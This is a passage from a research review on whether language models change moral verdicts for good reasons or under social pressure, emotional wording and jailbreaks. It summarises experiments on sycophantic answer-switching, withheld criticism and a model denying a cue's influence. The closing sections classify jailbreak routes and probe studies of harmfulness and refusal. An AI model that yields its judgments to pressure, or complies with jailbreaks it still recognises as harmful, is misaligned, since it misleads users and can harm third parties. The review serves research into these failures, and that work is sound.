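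The notes contained no argument, and they named the benchmark's answer as often as the other option. Kim and Flanigan calculate how often the model corrected an initially incorrect answer after a note named the benchmark's answer, and how often it abandoned an initially correct answer after a note named the other option. Their ratio *A* is the first rate divided by the second. An *A* of 2 means the model was twice as likely to change an incorrect answer as a correct one, while an *A* of 1 means it was equally likely to change either.

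A averaged 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones for strong notes. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models filter social pressure on factual questions but are "direction-blind" on moral ones. They repeated the test with an instruction to reason briefly before answering, and with one to judge independently of other people's opinions unless the evidence supported them.

| Instruction to the model | Correct moral answers overturned | Incorrect moral answers corrected | A, moral | A, factual |
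|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 37.1% | 36.8% | 1.04 | 1.58 |
| Reason briefly first | 50.7% | 51.0% | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Judge independently | 16.3% | 17.2% | 1.18 | 1.95 |

The evidence for a contrast between factual and moral questions is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests, because the comparison of A uses only nine models. Their factual ratios range from 0.75 to 3.26, with three below 1, and GPT-4o's ratio of 3.26 raises the average. Dividing the average rates instead of averaging the ratios gives about 1.26 for factual questions and 0.99 for moral ones. The difference between the two kinds of question is barely significant (p = 0.049, one-sided test).

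### The trouble with the answer key

A more serious problem is that, before any note appeared, the models' answers to the moral questions matched the benchmark's an average of 50.3% of the time. Random guessing would match about as often, because each question had two options and the answers were balanced. GPT-4o got 84.7% of the factual questions right and 48.6% of the moral ones.

This matters because both rates in A concern notes that name the option the model did not choose. The rates differ only in whether the model's first answer matches the benchmark's. If those matches are due to chance, the "correct" and "incorrect" answers are two random samples of the same answers, and notes should overturn about the same share of each. A will then be close to 1 regardless of how well the model responds to reasons.

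Suppose a model holds 600 of its 1,000 moral verdicts firmly and 400 loosely. A contrary note overturns 10% of the firm verdicts and 80% of the loose ones, so the model changes its verdict mainly where it is unsure, which is sensible. If we mark its answers with a key filled in by coin toss, half of each group comes out correct. The notes then overturn 38% of both the correct and the incorrect answers, so A, the rate for incorrect answers divided by the rate for correct ones, is 1. If the key instead matches 90% of the firm verdicts and half of the loose ones, the notes overturn 29% of the correct answers and 64% of the incorrect ones, and A is 2.2, even though the model has behaved the same way.

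An overall accuracy of 50% might hide better results on some questions. For example, models might do well on commonsense morality and badly on justice, or part of the data might have reversed labels. In the second case, the effects could cancel out and again leave A near 1. Accuracy for each of the four branches of ETHICS would help settle this, but Kim and Flanigan report it only for the moral questions as a whole, both in their results and in their appendices.

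Their check for ambiguous questions makes the problem look worse. They repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models had given the same first answer, and A on the moral questions was still close to 1, at 0.94. The counts behind this check imply that about 1,350 of the 2,000 moral questions passed the filter, and that the models' answers to them matched the benchmark only 51% of the time. On factual questions that passed the same filter, the figure was 78%. So the models largely agree with one another on the moral questions, but their shared answers match the benchmark's about as often as chance. The models might share a moral outlook that the people who labelled ETHICS did not, or just a preference for one of the option letters. Something may also have gone wrong when the examples became two-option questions, since it would be strange if GPT-4o could not tell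 everyday wrongdoing from innocent behaviour better than chance.

Kim and Flanigan say they use the labels as a reference, not as moral truth. That is reasonable and would answer someone who disputed only a few of the labels, but it doesn't answer this objection, because A can reveal selectivity only if the reference is connected with something the models might respond to.

Some of Kim and Flanigan's results don't depend on the key. The models changed about 37% of their moral answers after seeing contrary notes that gave no explanation. A real expert consensus would be some evidence, but an anonymous note claiming one gives little reason to believe it exists. Even among answers to which they had given a probability above 90%, the models changed 41% of the moral ones and 19% of the factual ones after seeing the notes. This suggests that actual models are less sensible than the imaginary one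 with firm and loose verdicts. But the analysis pools seven quite different models, and Kim and Flanigan call it exploratory.

Even with a perfect key, A wouldn't show whether a model would recognise a good reason if someone gave it one. The helpful and misleading notes use the same words and differ only in the letter they name, so neither kind contains a better reason. A model can tell them apart only by how sure it is of its own answer. A high value of A therefore shows that a model is less sure of its mistakes than of its correct answers, which is useful to know. To test whether a model recognises good reasons, an experiment would have to vary what the user says. For example, one user could report that their partner asked them to check a message, while another just repeats "you are wrong".

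### Making models harder to move

Several simple methods make models yield less, but their effect on selectivity is mostly unknown. In Kim and Flanigan's experiment, the instruction to judge independently more than halved the notes' influence on moral questions. It reduced helpful and harmful changes almost equally, which they take as a sign that the instruction can't restore selectivity. But with an answer key at chance, the two rates would fall together even if the instruction did restore selectivity. The factual questions are more informative, and there the instruction raised A from 1.59 to 1.95.

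Asking models to reason before answering had the opposite effect. The share of correct moral answers that GPT-4o gave up rose from 13% to 34%. When Kim and Flanigan let it reason for more than one or two sentences, GPT-4o gave up 56% of its correct moral answers after notes about expert opinion, compared with 10% without reasoning. They also used GPT-4o mini to classify 500 pieces of reasoning that ended in the answer given by a misleading note. The reasoning had incorporated the note in 82% of the moral cases and 63% of the factual ones. In one moral example, the note reported what most respondents had chosen, and the model reasoned that staying up late to help one's boss was commonly accepted at work and therefore morally acceptable. The notes seem to have gained another way to influence answers through the reasoning, though whether moral reasoning was classified as flawed depends partly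 on the same doubtful key.

Rabby and colleagues got better results in some models with a prompt that asked for reasoning. It told the model to consider the action, the intentions and the consequences in turn, to rely on what the image showed, and to ignore disagreement that the image did not support. The rate of switching on Moralise fell from 27.0% to 0.7% in Qwen3-VL-2B and from 65.6% to 13.7% in InternVL3.5-38B. But in Qwen3-VL-8B, the only other model they tried, the rate on MM-MoralBench rose from 6.7% to 15.0%. Because the prompt combined reasoning with an instruction to ignore unsupported disagreement, we can't tell which of the two caused the reductions.

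Their other method reduced switching in all three models on both collections. When a user disagrees, the program discards the conversation and asks the model the moral question five more times, with slightly altered versions of the image, such as a mirrored one. If at least three of the answers are usable and 60% or more of those agree, the program uses the majority verdict. Otherwise the model keeps its first answer. This is a good way to check whether the first verdict was a fluke. On Moralise, it reduced InternVL3.5-38B's switching rate from 65.6% to 7.0%.

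It also prevents anything the user says from affecting the judgment. If the picture shows a man forcing a car door and the user explains that a child is trapped inside, the five new evaluations leave out that information. In the private messages example, the program would discard both "you are wrong" and the partner's request. Rabby and colleagues report only how far switching fell, so their results do not show how many justified corrections either method prevented.

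The effects of instructions also vary a lot between models. Hong and colleagues told models to reason as a third person called Andrew, an idea drawn from research on people who talk to themselves by name. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then maintained its position for 4.02 turns of debate, up from 0.83. An instruction not to be sycophantic raised GPT-4o's resistance to stereotypes from 1.23 turns to 2.97, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's resistance in debates from 2.44 turns to 1.76. Neither prompt had a clear effect on resistance to false factual assumptions. A model that responded differently to reasons and bare objections should not need a third-person persona, and the large improvement in debates suggests that some models give way because of how the prompt addresses them.

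### Distance and allies

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, avoid relying on an answer key by using dilemmas that have no agreed answer. They asked eight models for a position on 78 moral dilemmas, using a scale from 1 (strongly preferring one option) to 7 (strongly preferring the other). For seven of the models they recorded the probability of each number, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 they estimated it from 20 answers. These probabilities let them detect a loss of confidence even when the verdict stays the same.

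In the first study, researchers reminded each model of its answer and gave it an argument for a position on the other side of the scale or at its midpoint. The models generally moved a larger share of the distance when the position was nearby. GPT-5.4 moved 47% of the distance on average when the position was one or two points away, but only 13% when it was four or more points away. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 46% and 12%. Five of the eight models showed a significant decline with distance, while DeepSeek-V3.2 moved a larger share of the way towards distant positions.

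An opposing position can be close to a model's own only if the model starts near the middle of the scale, so many of the nearby cases come from dilemmas on which the model was already undecided. Wang and Koch adjust for this statistically. The decline also appears between distances of three and four points, which are possible in almost every dilemma. In Sonnet 4.5, an argument raised the probability of the position it supported by 10.6 percentage points when that position was three points away on the scale, and by 0.2 percentage points when it was four points away.

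It can be reasonable to give less weight to views far from one's own. Christensen's diner was right to pay little attention to a friend who thought each share of the bill was $450. If a model has good grounds for thinking that an act is clearly wrong, it should need a stronger argument to conclude that the act is perfectly fine than to conclude that it is a close call. We might therefore expect this pattern from an agent that weighs new considerations against those it already has.

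But the same pattern could come from a model that tends to compromise regardless of the argument. Wang and Koch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness, clarity and fit with the position they supported. Accounting for these ratings, along with length and emotional tone, changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3% to 19%, so the effect was largely independent of the arguments' rated quality. The additional measures explained only two to six percentage points of the variation in how far models moved.

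This is some evidence that social position matters more than reasons, but it isn't decisive. One program's rating of persuasiveness is a poor measure of whether an argument is sound, and the arguments may have been too similar in quality for their differences to show. A better test would give the model a strong and a weak argument for the same position. Another would give it a decisive fact. For example, learning that the partner asked for a message to be read should change a model's judgment of reading that message from "clearly wrong" to "fine" in one step. A model that discounted anything far from its current judgment would resist even this. The experiment used dilemmas chosen because both options are defensible, which contain no such fact, so we can't learn from it whether a decisive fact would change a model's judgment.

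Wang and Koch say that proximity, ownership and headcount "are not forms of evidence", and see the results as biases that models have picked up from people. They found no consistent effect of distance on 17 factual questions, and suggest that the effect is specific to moral judgment. This comparison is a little unfair, since a position of 3 out of 7 makes sense on a moral dilemma but hardly on a factual question with only two answers, such as which of two chemical claims is true.

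In another study, seven of the models discussed each dilemma with three copies of themselves, each assigned a position to argue. Wang and Koch varied how many copies supported the model's first answer and recorded how often the model's probability for that answer fell below one half. For the five more capable models, this happened in 14.5% of trials with three supporters, 8.7% with two, 7.3% with one and 41.5% with none. For the two less capable models, the figures were 25.9%, 40.2%, 69.1% and 91.5%.

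The less capable models apparently respond to how many peers agree with them. The others respond very differently to one supporter than to none, which is hard to justify if only the number of supporters matters. If each peer were an independent judge who was right 60% of the time, a model that started at 80% confidence should end at 93% with three supporters, 86% with two, 73% with one and 54% with none. Each lost supporter should lower confidence more than the last, but confidence should still be highest when all three peers agree with the model. In three of the five more capable models, it was highest when one peer supported the model and two opposed it.

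Part of this oddity may come from the measurement. A model that moves from 5 to 6 on the scale has become more convinced of its original side, but it is counted as abandoning its answer because it has lost confidence in the number 5. The peers also gave arguments, so a single ally may have helped by answering the other two. That would be responsiveness to reasons, and it would explain why losing the last ally matters so much. To test this, we would need to see whether an ally who offers a bad argument, or none, helps as much. The peers' persuasiveness ratings in this study also fell from about 4.0 to 2.6 out of 7 as their positions became more distant, which makes it even harder to separate the effect of a peer's position from the effect of how well it argues.

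### Sources, and how much newer models have changed

The remaining study first tests the model without giving it arguments, which makes the results easier to interpret. Wang and Koch chose a position that the model did not favour and presented it as a previous answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. In a separate comparison, they told the model "Consider position X when answering". The table shows how often the model then gave the position they had chosen a higher probability than the one it had originally favoured.

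| Model | Its own previous answer | The user's | Another AI's | "Consider position X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% | 90% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% | 85% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 54% |

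No model gave more weight to an answer attributed to the user than to one attributed to itself. For some models, the word "your" seems to matter a great deal. On a smaller set of dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted the planted position 81% of the time when the prompt said "Note that your previous answer was X", but 11% of the time when it said that an earlier response had been X. A past judgment can be evidence for someone who remembers having thought carefully about it, but these models had no such memory, and the judgment was fabricated. A user who wanted a model to approve of reading the messages might therefore do better to claim that it had already approved than to disagree with it.

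Wang and Koch then added an argument for the position that the model had originally favoured. Seven of the eight models kept between 26% and 47% of the positions they had adopted, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%. Wang and Koch compare this to the way people defend a commitment once they have made it, but the models had no previous commitment to defend, because each trial was a new conversation in which the prompt repeated the claim about the earlier answer. The result does show that a bare claim about who held a position sometimes had more influence than an argument against it, though in most models the argument usually had more.

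The table also gives some idea of how far results from older models still hold. Kim and Flanigan, Rabby and colleagues, and Hong and colleagues all relied heavily on models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o. In Wang and Koch's trials, GPT-4o adopted the user's supposed position 44% of the time, four times as often as GPT-5.4. So the older rates of yielding probably overstate how often newer models from the same developers give in to a bare claim. However, this comparison concerns a single line in a prompt, and none of the four teams repeated the two-turn or five-turn tests on GPT-5.4.

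Not every recent model has become firm. In the factual tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 gave in to users far more often than Claude Opus 5, although both belong to the same generation. The newer models that Wang and Koch tested also held their positions for longer among their peers, but GPT-5.4 abandoned its first answer in 60% of trials when all three peers opposed it, more often than GPT-4o did.

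The strangest result is in the last column of the table. GPT-5.4 hardly changed its answers when the prompt attributed a position to someone, but it adopted the position 85% of the time when the prompt said to consider it. Being told to consider a position is not a reason to think it correct. Perhaps GPT-5.4 read this as an instruction to give that position as its answer. If so, it may have obeyed the user without changing its judgment, as a model can when it speaks for an unscrupulous character.

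## Emotional appeals and persuasive wording

In one version of the private messages case, the user says they have not slept for a week and feel sick with suspicion. Whether this gives the model a reason to change its verdict depends on how the emotion relates to the act. Mentioning an emotion can convey a morally relevant fact, as when someone warns that a planned prank will terrify a friend. An emotion can also be a fitting response to such a fact, as anger is to being cheated. The only kind that is clearly not a reason is *incidental* emotion, which has nothing to do with the act, such as the good mood of someone who has just won a raffle.

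The user's distress could be any of these. As a report that someone is suffering, it raises the earlier dispute about whether suffering can outweigh the partner's privacy. The suspicion might also be fitting. If the partner lied about where they spent the weekend, some people would think the lie weakens the partner's claim to privacy. But then the lie is the reason, and the model should ask about it instead of treating the strength of the feeling as proof. If the user can't sleep because of building work next door, the distress is incidental and should not change the verdict. (A user may also feign distress to get help, which raises a separate question about manipulation.)

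When an experiment asks for a single moral rating, that rating may combine how wrong the act was with how much the user is to blame. An emotion that bears only on how harshly to judge the user can therefore distort the results.

### Adding an emotion to an act

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added emotions to short descriptions of acts without changing the acts. GPT-5.1 chose a positive and a negative emotion for each description and inserted them using one of four templates. For example, a parent who cuts their teenage daughter off from the internet does so "feeling relief" in one version and "feeling sadness" in another. Seven models then rated the original and both new versions on a scale from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).

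The main test used 4,678 contested situations from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Positive emotions raised Qwen-3-8B's ratings by 1.21 points on average, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. The ratings from more capable models changed much less. GPT-5.1's rose by 0.12 with positive emotions and fell by 0.24 with negative ones, while Gemini-3-Flash's dropped slightly in both cases.

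A second test measured reversals, using 1,008 claims about what people deserve. The claims came in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable. In one group, the narrator expects their boyfriend to take them to dinner. The reasonable claims give their anniversary or their birthday as the reason, and the unreasonable ones give his brother's death or the narrator's having cheated on him. Saim and Jiang counted a reversal when the emotion changed which pair had the higher average rating. Negative emotions caused reversals in 20% of groups for Llama-3.1-8B, the highest rate of any model, but in only 3% for GPT-5.1 and 4% for Gemini-3-Flash. Their formula also counts changes from the wrong order to the right one. Saim and Jiang don't report how often the order changes when a model just rates the same claims again, so the 3% and 4% may be largely noise.

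A bigger problem is that the emotions are often relevant to the moral judgment. One of the templates begins "Out of [emotion]", which gives the narrator's motive. Cutting a daughter off from the internet out of compassion is different from doing it out of disgust, and many moral theories would treat that difference as morally relevant. Saim and Jiang draw on affect-as-information theory, which holds that people use emotional states as a shortcut when evaluating something. The theory is usually about the judge's own feelings, such as a good mood on a sunny day, but here the feelings belong to the person being judged. The rating prompt also instructed models to consider how much the added emotion changed the act's acceptability, which suggests that it should.

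Remorse is a negative emotion, but it raised ratings in most models, while relief often lowered them. Saim and Jiang call the effect of remorse paradoxical, though it is only paradoxical if we expect a model's ratings to depend on whether an emotion is pleasant. They suggest that remorse shows that the narrator recognises having done wrong, while relief implies that the narrator had expected trouble. All four human raters also gave higher ratings to acts done with remorse, so people seem to make similar inferences.

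Whether remorse is irrelevant depends on what the rating measures. Someone who reads their partner's messages and feels terrible about it has invaded the partner's privacy as much as someone who enjoys it, and remorse is fitting only if the act was wrong. But remorse affects how harshly we should judge the person, and a scale that ends in "praiseworthy" encourages raters to judge the person too. A better experiment would ask separately whether the act was wrong and how much the narrator is to blame. If remorse affected only a model's second answer, the model would show some of the orderly pattern that receptivity to reasons requires.

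The comparison with people is also weaker than it sounds. The four raters judged 100 situations, and their scores averaged 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 for the versions with positive emotions and 4.07 for those with negative ones. Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the models' systematic shifts. That contrast is fair for Qwen-3-8B, but with negative emotions one rater's average fell by 0.26 points and another's rose by 0.85, both larger changes than GPT-5.1's. The raters did respond to emotion, but not in the same direction, and four people are too few to show how people in general respond.

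### Rewording everyday dilemmas

To judge how much emotional wording matters, we need to compare it with other rewording. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in eleven ways. Surface edits removed a sentence or changed a trivial detail, such as the weather. Changes of viewpoint retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang. Persuasion cues added short statements such as "I feel like I messed up here" or "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". Four models then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or asked for more information. The table shows how often each kind of rewrite changed the verdict.

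| Model | Surface edits | Changes of viewpoint | Persuasion cues | Three runs on the original not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use the last column as a noise floor, but it is too high for that purpose and makes the persuasion cues look ineffective in DeepSeek V3 and nearly so in Qwen2.5. If only two verdicts are possible, a single new run should differ from the majority of three runs only a third to two thirds as often as three runs fail to agree. For DeepSeek V3, that is between 4.5% and 9%, so the cues probably had a small effect there too.

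Across all eleven rewrites, 12.4% of verdicts changed, and 58% of those changes reversed whether the narrator was at fault. So about 7% of all verdicts were moral reversals, some of them by chance. In the remaining changes, the judgment of the narrator stayed the same. For example, a verdict that changes from "the other party is at fault" to "no one is at fault" clears the narrator both times.

The persuasion cues also mix emotion with evidence, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" gives the model information about the narrator's past behaviour, which may be relevant to who is at fault. "I feel like I messed up here" comes closer to pure emotion, and it changed 10.5% of verdicts. But it is also testimony from someone who was there, and people don't often exaggerate their own guilt when they ask strangers to judge them.

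When narrators defended themselves, the models became slightly more likely to blame them. In one dilemma, a man had questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models initially found no one at fault, but three of the four blamed him after his closing question about whether he was in the wrong was changed to "I don't think I did anything wrong here". A sycophantic model should have become less likely to blame him. However, the edit also removed his self-doubt, and in another dilemma it removed the sentence "I felt bad for blowing up". The models may therefore have been responding to a lack of remorse, which again relates more to the person than to the act.

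The changes of viewpoint had a larger effect than the persuasion cues in every model. This is partly reasonable, since we might trust a story less when the person telling it has an interest in the verdict. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva also describe tailoring the evaluation prompts to each format, so the instructions may have caused some of the effect. In a smaller sample, moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt (the instructions placed before the conversation) changed 22.5% of verdicts on unedited dilemmas. That sample contained more of the less stable verdicts, so the rate is not directly comparable with those in the table. Still, the position of the instructions is clearly not a reason to change a moral verdict, and moving them adds no emotion, so models that change their verdicts after an emotional appeal may not be especially sensitive to emotion.

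### The same plea for opposite sides

Adding a sentence to a prompt may change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the request in that sentence. For example, it makes the prompt longer and may make it look like a test. To address this, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, used each sentence twice, once in favor of each option. They asked models which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old people. One prompt added "It would make me really happy if you favored" the young group, another added the same sentence for the old group, and a third added nothing.

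Suppose a model saves the old group 60% of the time without a plea, 75% of the time when the plea favours the old, and 35% when it favours the young. The difference of 40 percentage points between the two pleas must come from the group each one names, because features they share, such as length or emotional tone, can't explain it. The model is also easier to push towards the young than towards the old, since the plea for the young shifts its answers by 25 points from the rate without a plea and the plea for the old shifts them by 15.

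This design also comes close to the test suggested earlier, in which two users present the same facts and insist on opposite verdicts. If the user's happiness is a good reason to save the young in one prompt, it is an equally good reason to save the old in the other. A model that follows both pleas is choosing whom to save by what pleases the user. This may be harmless when each group has five members, but not when three people are favoured over nine. Blandfort and colleagues tested groups of one to ten people and report only averages, so we can't tell how many of the changes were harmless. A cue may also be a legitimate reason even if a model follows it in both directions. For example, one cue reports a survey in which people preferred to save a certain group, and a model might reasonably give the survey some weight whichever group it favoured.

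The study tested seven kinds of cue on models from five families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. In the rescue task, a cue changed the rate at which a model chose a group by an average of 15.0 percentage points. The average change was 17.7 points on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, and 12.3 points on DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral choices. Repeating the prompts without a cue changed the rates by only 1.1 to 2.5 points, so random variation can't explain these shifts.

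Emotional appeals, stated user preferences and role-play were the strongest influences in the rescue task. Letting models reason before answering reduced the influence of these three cues by an average of 65% in that task, but by only 5% to 26% on BBQ. Reasoning roughly tripled the influence of another cue, however, which showed the model three examples where the smaller group was saved. This was apparently because models took the examples as evidence of a hidden rule.

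In the rescue task, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects pushed the model away from the group the cue favoured. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, the figure was 75%. Models that wrote out their reasoning often mentioned fairness or discrimination in these cases, as if they had taken the plea as a sign of prejudice and overcorrected. The plea is still changing the choice, even if the result may look like admirable resistance. If saving the young would make the user happy, that is no reason to save the old, and a model that recognised the plea as irrelevant would make the same choice with or without it.

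Blandfort and colleagues also asked models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them. In 78% of the trials they examined where a cue had backfired, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. Some of these denials may be true. If a cue raises the rate of a choice from 50% to 65%, about three quarters of the choices made with the cue would have happened anyway. But a model's denial can't replace comparing its choices with those it makes under other prompts.

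*Bad company corrupts good morals* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that long negative stories make models less accurate on moral questions. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy, for instance, fell from 60% to 49% after 100 first-person stories of extreme violence. But the main test compares these stories with no added text, so neutral text of the same length might have had the same effect. Yu and colleagues also dismiss increases in accuracy as signs of instability, and they discuss results for Qwen models that are missing from their list of models tested. They did find larger drops after first-person stories than after equivalent third-person ones. Length can't easily explain that difference, but it concerns the narrator's voice rather than emotion. The study therefore provides little evidence that emotional stories change moral judgments.

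### A changed judgment or a softened reply

A friend who thinks you behaved badly may tactfully say nothing about it while you are crying, without having changed their mind. To test whether models do something similar, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared what seven models said about an act with what they said to the person who had done it, in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*. They first asked each model to comment on the narrator's actions in 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, using five versions of the request and taking the majority verdict. They then gave the model each post as a message from the user, with no request for an evaluation.

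In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as someone who was a jerk at college. He keeps quiet, pushes the other jurors during deliberations, and celebrates the resulting 18-year sentence. When a model is asked to evaluate this, its reply describes his conduct as highly unethical. When the user is the juror, the reply only suggests that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. When the prompt also mentions that the user has been feeling sad lately, the reply describes it as understandable that he might feel some satisfaction.

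Of the posts where a model had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama-3.3-70B) received a reply that didn't say so. But only the first condition asks for an evaluation. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a dilemma without asking for a verdict, the share of replies that put the narrator at fault fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of replies gave no verdict. Some of the difference that Li and colleagues attribute to sycophancy may therefore arise because the models weren't asked for a judgment.

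Their results on emotion avoid this problem because they compare replies to the same post with and without a note about the user's recent mood. The note is also a better example of incidental emotion than most of Saim and Jiang's additions, because nothing connects the mood with the act. On average, loneliness increased the share of withheld criticisms by 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most sensitive, with increases of 17 to 25 points. Li and colleagues suggest that models treat emotion as a sign of vulnerability, which fits loneliness better than joy. Perhaps any mention of the user's feelings makes models treat the conversation as being about feelings.

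These changes don't show that the models judged the acts differently. GPT-4.1 classified the replies under instructions to ignore tone and to count a reply as "not wrong" if it didn't suggest any wrongdoing. "That sounds like an exhausting week" and "You did nothing wrong" would therefore receive the same label, although only the second is a verdict.

In a second test, which used 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, Li and colleagues counted taking no stance separately from agreeing. When the user was sad, lonely, distressed or angry, models more often took no stance, and they generally became less likely to move from partial to full agreement. They rarely went from disagreement to agreement. When the user was angry, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that changed to no stance rose by 63 percentage points, although GPT-4o had initially disagreed with only about 38 of the opinions.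 These results suggest that a user's negative emotions mostly lead models to avoid taking a stance rather than to reverse their view.

Leaving out a moral judgment can still be a serious failure of candour. People who post on r/AmItheAsshole want to know whether they acted wrongly, and someone who receives only comfort may infer that they did not. But this differs from a moral reversal, because the omitted judgment may not have changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's main test required a verdict, so it gives better evidence that wording can change the verdict itself. Changing the viewpoint moved models' verdicts from blaming one party towards blaming everyone or no one, and tact towards the narrator would not explain that shift.

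Li and colleagues collected only one reply to each post, so they could not check whether the model still held its original judgment. One way to check would be to follow a comforting reply with a direct question. In the private messages case, the model might tell the sleepless user that suspicion is exhausting and say nothing about privacy. If the user then asks whether reading the messages would be wrong and the model says yes, it had softened its reply without changing its judgment. But the direct question might itself prompt a verdict that was not otherwise affecting the model's behaviour, so a request for help would be a better test. If the user asks how to get past the phone's lock and the model kindly declines because the partner hasn't agreed, it is still acting on its original judgment.

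## What a successful jailbreak changes

Suppose the model refuses to explain how to get past the phone's lock, and then a jailbreak gets it to explain. This is a moral reversal, but the model's moral judgment may not have changed. The table lists six things that can happen when a jailbreak succeeds, and what each implies about the model's judgment, receptivity and reactivity.

| What happens | In the phone example | Did the moral judgment reverse? | What failed? |
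|---|---|---|---|
| A lie deceives the model about the facts | The user falsely says the partner asked for help | No, the model judged a different case | Neither capacity, if the lie was credible |
| The model doesn't recognise the request | The user disguises what they are asking for | No, the model never judged this request | Receptivity |
| An argument persuades the model that the act is permissible | The model accepts that partners owe each other access to everything | Yes | Receptivity, if the argument is bad |
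| The model speaks as a character | A fictional thief gives instructions that work | Not necessarily | Reactivity, if the model still judges the act wrong |
| The model still classes the act as harmful but no longer refuses | The model would call the request harmful if someone asked | Probably not | Reactivity, if the model also judges the act wrong |
| Meaningless text moves the model | A string of symbols accompanies the request | Not for any reason | Unclear |

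A model that believes a credible lie responds correctly to the facts as it understands them, though whether the lie excuses the model is a separate question. If the lie is absurd, however, the model has missed a reason to doubt it, which is a failure of receptivity.

*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) describes models that decode a disguised request well enough to follow it but fail to identify it as one they should refuse. This is stranger than a person failing to recognise a request, because someone who can't understand a request can't carry it out either.

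Persuasion is the only item in the table that clearly changes the model's moral judgment. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Morality Attacks* (Su, Mingen and colleagues, 2026) found that adversarial prompts, including persuasive ones, can also change models' verdicts on moral questions. In role-play, by contrast, *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) found that the model's internal distinction between harmful and benign requests stays strong at the request but weakens where the answer begins.

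Meaningless text can't be a reason for anything. If the model complies while still judging the act wrong, its compliance looks like a failure of reactivity. But the text may instead have disrupted the process that normally produces the model's answers, in which case we would learn little from the model's compliance about how that process responds to reasons.

Because a transcript often can't distinguish these cases, researchers have looked for signs inside the model that it still represents the request as harmful.

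### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

Each layer of a language model represents the input text as lists of numbers. A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict a feature of the text, such as whether a request is harmful.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to three small open models. The researchers examined each model's internal state at two points: the end of the user's request, and after the markers that close the user's turn, just before the answer begins. At each point, they separately averaged the states for harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the states for requests the model got wrong, either by accepting a harmful one or refusing a harmless one.

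When a model accepted a harmful request, the model's internal representation of it at the end of the request usually clustered with those of other harmful requests. A few tokens later, it clustered with those of accepted requests. When a model wrongly refused a harmless request, the representation clustered first with those of harmless requests and then with those of refused ones. So the models seem to represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it.

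Zhao and colleagues also tried using the state at the end of the request to detect successful jailbreaks. The table shows how often that state was still on the harmful side.

| How the model came to comply | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless text | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| A ready-made prompt around the request | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Persuasive rewording | 42% | 65% | 75% |
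| No jailbreak | 94% | 59% | 55% |

With meaningless text, the models nearly always complied while still representing the request as harmful. Persuasive rewording led them to represent between a quarter and more than half of the requests as harmless, as we would expect if they had accepted an argument. But the rewording also changes the request, so the models may have failed to recognise the harmful request. Rewording the requests in the same style without an argument would help distinguish these explanations.

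The last row covers harmful requests that the models accepted without a jailbreak. Llama 3 and Qwen2 placed over 40% of them on the harmless side. A model that complies with one of these requests may never have classed it as harmful, in which case there was no judgment to reverse.

*HARC* (2026) also reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in certain layers in five families of models. The separation is therefore unlikely to be specific to the three models that Zhao and colleagues studied, although researchers can only look for it in models whose internal states they can access.

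### What a probe can establish

A successful probe shows that a model's internal state contains some information, but not that the model uses it. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) could detect moral content with perfect accuracy at each of 25 stages in the training of OLMo-3, an open model with seven billion weights. Many of these stages came before post-training taught the model to refuse anything, so the presence of the information can't explain why it refuses.

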